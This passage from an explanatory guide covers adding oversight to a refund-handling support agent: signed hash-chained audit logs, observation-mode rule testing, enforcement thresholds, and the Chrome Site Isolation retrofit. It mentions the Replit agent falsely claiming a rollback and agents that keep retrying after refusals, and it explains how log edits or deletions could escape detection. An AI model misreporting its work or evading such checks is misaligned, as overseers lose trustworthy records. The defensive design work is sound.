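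The default settings are a bigger problem. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that by default these records include only details such as model names, token counts and durations, because prompts and arguments may contain sensitive data. A default record would therefore show that the agent called the refund tool at 10:14, but not the order or the amount. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately and putting a reference to it in the record, so that a company can restrict who reads the content.

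Monitoring systems can also keep only a sample of their records to save money. A sample is enough to find slow tool calls, but an audit log must record every refund.

The format may still change. OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The shop should therefore define its own audit record and copy OpenTelemetry's fields into it.

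The gateway should write two log entries for each action. For a refund, it records the decision before the refund runs and the outcome when the payment company replies. If the gateway crashes in between, the log contains a decision with no outcome, so an employee knows to ask the payment company what happened.

Records of approvals need as much detail as records of refunds. Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that properly waits for approval before making a purchase but records only an approval code. The purchase may have been fine, but nobody can later prove who approved it or what the approver saw.

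The agent's own summary can't fill these gaps because it is model output and may be false, as the Replit agent's claim about the rollback was. The summary may help an investigator decide where to look, but the evidence has to come from the gateway and the payment company.

### Making changes to the log visible

An employee who can edit the log could hide a mistake by changing an $800 refund to $80. A hash chain makes such a change visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. The gateway computes each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

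codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone edits entry 500, its code and every later code no longer match. An employee who can edit the database could recalculate them all, so the gateway also has a separate key service sign each code. An employee who can't use the signing key can't produce valid signatures for the new codes.

Oswal and Cadeddu, whose system uses such a log, acknowledge that an operator with access to both could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier copy could detect the change. The shop should therefore send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, every day. This also exposes an employee who deletes the newest entries, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the shortened chain still looks valid.

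A valid chain shows that nobody changed the entries after the gateway wrote them. The gateway could still have written a false entry or missed a refund, so the shop also has to compare the log with the payment company's records.

The software that verifies the chain can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu report that their verifier checked nothing for fifty days while showing its status as ready. The team can test its own verifier by changing one entry in a copy of the log and checking that this triggers an alarm.

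### Why nobody can rebuild missing records

If the shop starts its log in January, it can't reconstruct December's refunds. The payment company can supply amounts and dates, but it never received the ticket number, the employee's name or the version of the refund rule. The order database contains each order's current status, which may differ from its status when the agent acted. Rerunning the old tickets through the model wouldn't help either, because it might produce different tool calls, and the instructions or the model itself may have changed since.

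The shop can at least start recording quickly. In October, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of a tool that records running Linux programs from the kernel, without changes to their code. But OpenTelemetry warns that the tool can't derive business events by itself, so the refund function still needs its own log entries.

### Running the rules in observation mode

By week 6, the support agent has its own identity and complete records. The shop now turns on its refund rule in observation mode, the mode that Amazon's "log only" setting provides.

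Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the rule would refuse 40 of them. Employees review all 40 and decide that 35 were legitimate. They sort the results by the condition that failed:

| Condition that failed | Would-be refusals | Legitimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order and ticket have the same customer | 17 | 14 | Link orders placed as a guest to the customer's account once the customer has confirmed the email address |
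| The amount is at most $100 | 11 | 11 | Send the refund to a supervisor |
| The order is the one chosen on the ticket | 8 | 6 | Let customers choose several orders on one ticket |
| The day's total is at most $2,000 | 4 | 4 | Send further refunds that day to a supervisor |
| Total | 40 | 35 | |

Linking the guest orders corrects the data behind the 14 mistaken refusals and keeps the first condition in place. Deleting that condition would also end those refusals, but the shop would then pay the three wrong customers that the condition caught. The team should test each revision against the recorded actions to confirm that it still refuses the five bad ones, which is only possible if the log includes the arguments and the state of the order at the time.

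Suppose that after these changes the rule refuses eight actions a day, the five bad ones and three legitimate ones, and holds fifteen more for a supervisor.

Some of the shop's policies should never become automatic refusals. Koch and Wellbrock suggest enforcing a rule while the agent is running only if software can observe the action beforehand, the rule is precise enough to apply, and there is still time to intervene. "Refund only the customer's own order" meets all three conditions. "Be generous with loyal customers" isn't precise enough, so an employee should decide those cases.

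Employees also have to check what the rule allowed. Suppose they check 100 of the first day's 960 allowed actions, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. When a sample of n contains no cases, statisticians often use 3/n as an approximate upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3%, so the rule could still be allowing up to about 29 bad actions a day. After 1,000 random checks without a bad action, the limit falls to 0.3%, or about three a day.

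### Deciding when to enforce

In observation mode, the five bad refunds a day still go out. At $80 each, they cost the shop $5,600 over two weeks. The shop can reduce this loss by enforcing the simplest limits immediately, such as a $500 ceiling that no legitimate refund has ever reached.

For the rest, it can compare the cost of a missed bad refund with the cost of refusing a good one. If p is the share of refusals that are correct, L the loss from a bad refund and C the cost of a mistaken refusal, enforcement pays when:

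p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (L + C)

If the loss is $80 and the employee's time and the customer's delay cost $10, the threshold is 10/90, or about 11%. The first version of the rule was correct in 5 of 40 refusals, or 12.5%, so the savings from enforcing it would barely have exceeded the cost. The revised version is correct in 5 of 8, or 62.5%.

The formula leaves out the number of people available. If each case takes six minutes, 40 refusals a day take four hours, and an overloaded team will start looking for ways around the rule. The revised rule produces 23 cases, including those for the supervisor, and handling all of them takes about two hours and 20 minutes.

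A sensible level for this shop would be fewer than five mistaken refusals per 1,000 actions for two weeks in a row, with an employee assigned to handle them. That number is a judgment, not a standard. A hospital whose agent orders medicines would need to consider how much harm a mistaken refusal could do. Two weeks won't include every rare legitimate case, so employees must still be able to approve exceptions afterwards.

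Observation mode also can't show how the agent responds to a real refusal. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a person who gets an error usually reads it and stops, while an agent may keep retrying. Those retries could fill the log with refusals, so their system keeps one running entry for each kind of unrecognized action. The shop can limit the risk from retries by enforcing the rule on only a tenth of tickets for the first week.

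### Wrapping, moving or rebuilding

The shop can add these controls by putting them around the existing agent, moving the agent to a platform that has some of them, or building a new agent. The delays below are rough estimates for a small team.

| | Wrap the agent | Move it to a platform | Rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | A gateway, an audit log and new credentials | Platform fees, new tool connections and setup of each control | Most of the original development again, plus running two agents during the change |
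| Delay | Weeks | One to three months | Several months |
| What may break | Other programs that used the old key; all tickets during a gateway outage | Saved sessions, integrations and monitoring | Unwritten exceptions that staff and customers rely on |
| Gaps that remain | Faulty approvals inside the framework; little tracking of where data came from | Calls that bypass the platform; undo for outside effects | Anything outside companies don't support; all the old missing records |

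Wrapping is the fastest because the agent's instructions and model stay the same, but it isn't cheap. Oswal and Cadeddu are unusually open about the costs of their own system, which checks each action before the agent carries it out:

- **Delay on every action.** The agent has to wait for a network trip, a policy decision and a write to durable storage. Oswal and Cadeddu give no figures. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a test program made each policy decision in a few millionths of a second, so the network and the storage probably account for most of the delay.
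- **An extra process beside each agent.** This process, called a sidecar, obtains and renews the agent's credentials. Each agent needs another container, a shared storage area, a registration entry and a changed deployment. Oswal and Cadeddu call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.
- **Outages that become refusals.** If the checking service is down, every agent that depends on it stops. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, which at 1,000 actions a day would mean about 30 refusals.
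- **More code at the start.** The first controlled agent needed several times as much code as an uncontrolled one. Later agents can reuse most of it.

Signing the log can add further delay. Each code depends on the one before it, so the gateway has to sign entries one at a time, and busy agents may have to wait. The gateway can instead store the entry, let the action run and sign a moment later, but someone could change the entry without leaving a trace before it is signed. The support agent acts about once every 86 seconds on average, so the shop can sign first and avoid this risk.

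These admissions are more convincing than the paper's case for buying such a system. Oswal and Cadeddu have only a few private pilots and report no measured results. They also concede that simple checks inside the agent's process are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organization, and never has to prove anything to an outsider.

The support agent meets the first condition but fails the last because banks and customers dispute refunds. It would be best to send only refunds and emails through the gateway and the signed log. Order lookups change nothing, so they need only a restricted credential and ordinary records. The shop has a single agent, so it would need only one sidecar.

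Moving to a platform makes sense if the shop needs hosting anyway or expects to run many agents. But the shop still has to configure the controls and block ways to bypass them, and it may become dependent on one vendor's rules and log format.

A rebuild is justified when the missing control belongs inside the agent's loop. If the shop has to know which email a customer's address came from, it may need a different kind of planner. If it wants completed steps to survive a restart, it can rewrite the agent on a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, though that wouldn't fix the approval leak. A rebuild also lets developers design the agent from the start to save the old value before every change.

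The shop should wrap the existing agent first. The records will then show which remaining gaps cause trouble. If the shop later moves or rebuilds the agent, it can reuse the rules, the identity and the log.

### What a retrofit cost Chrome

Few projects have published figures that could test Anderson's 1972 warning about retrofitting. Google's Site Isolation for the Chrome browser is an exception.

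Chrome used to display pages from different websites in the same process, the operating system's basic unit of separation. An attacker's page that exploited a bug could read data from another site in the same process, such as a bank. Site Isolation gives each site its own process.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the change to Chrome took five years. About 350 people added or changed around 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. Chrome used 9–13% more memory afterwards, and pages took up to 2.25% longer to begin showing content.

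The hardest part was changing other features that relied on the old design. A single page can contain frames from several sites, and Chrome's code was written to go through all of them in one process. Searching for a word on the page worked that way, and printing and screen readers also needed changes. The accounting script that shares the agent's payment key is a small example of the same problem, because it works only while the control is missing.

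Google introduced the change gradually. It first isolated browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads, then let companies isolate selected sites, and then tested the full version on a percentage of users. Companies in the second stage reported at least 24 problems early on. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) says the desktop version did not begin to defend against fully compromised page processes until Chrome 77, more than a year after the 2018 launch. On Android, that release isolated only sites where users enter passwords.

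Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox. It began work on its version in April 2018 and started rolling it out in May 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021).

These figures show that a retrofit can be slow and laborious, but not how much effort an early start would have saved. Reis and colleagues note that earlier research browsers also separated sites but couldn't handle the whole web. So some of the five years went into making the browser compatible with existing websites, work that a new browser would have needed too.

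The retrofit also worked. Reports of bugs that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before launch to two in the six months after. The retrofit even helped against Spectre, a kind of processor attack that researchers discovered after the work had begun.

A support agent is far smaller than Chrome, and its tool calls already pass through one harness, so most of its controls should take weeks rather than years to add. The work grows with the number of programs, employees and customers that depend on the agent's current behavior.

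### The case for adding controls later

A good argument against building everything in at the start is that early designers have to guess. Site Isolation includes a filter that keeps one site's private data out of another site's process. If the filter had relied on the labels that websites put on their files, it would have blocked 20% of responses, because many labels are wrong. Google's engineers made it also inspect the start of each file, and it then blocked less than 1%. They could measure this only because they had a real web to test on. The shop's rule on guest orders had the same kind of flaw, and observation on real tickets revealed it.

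Slow approval can also lead teams to hide their agents, which leaves the company with no controls on them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. At some of these organizations, teams stopped asking for permission when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval. AWS sells agent platforms and has an interest in faster adoption, but Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell controls, expect the same result from any process that requires a person to register each agent first.

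This argument is strongest for detailed rules, which developers can improve after seeing real traffic. It is weak for records and separate credentials, which require little guessing about what the agent will do and don't slow a team down much. A developer can request a separate payment key and start recording tool-call arguments in the agent's first week, then write the detailed refund rule after a month of real tickets.
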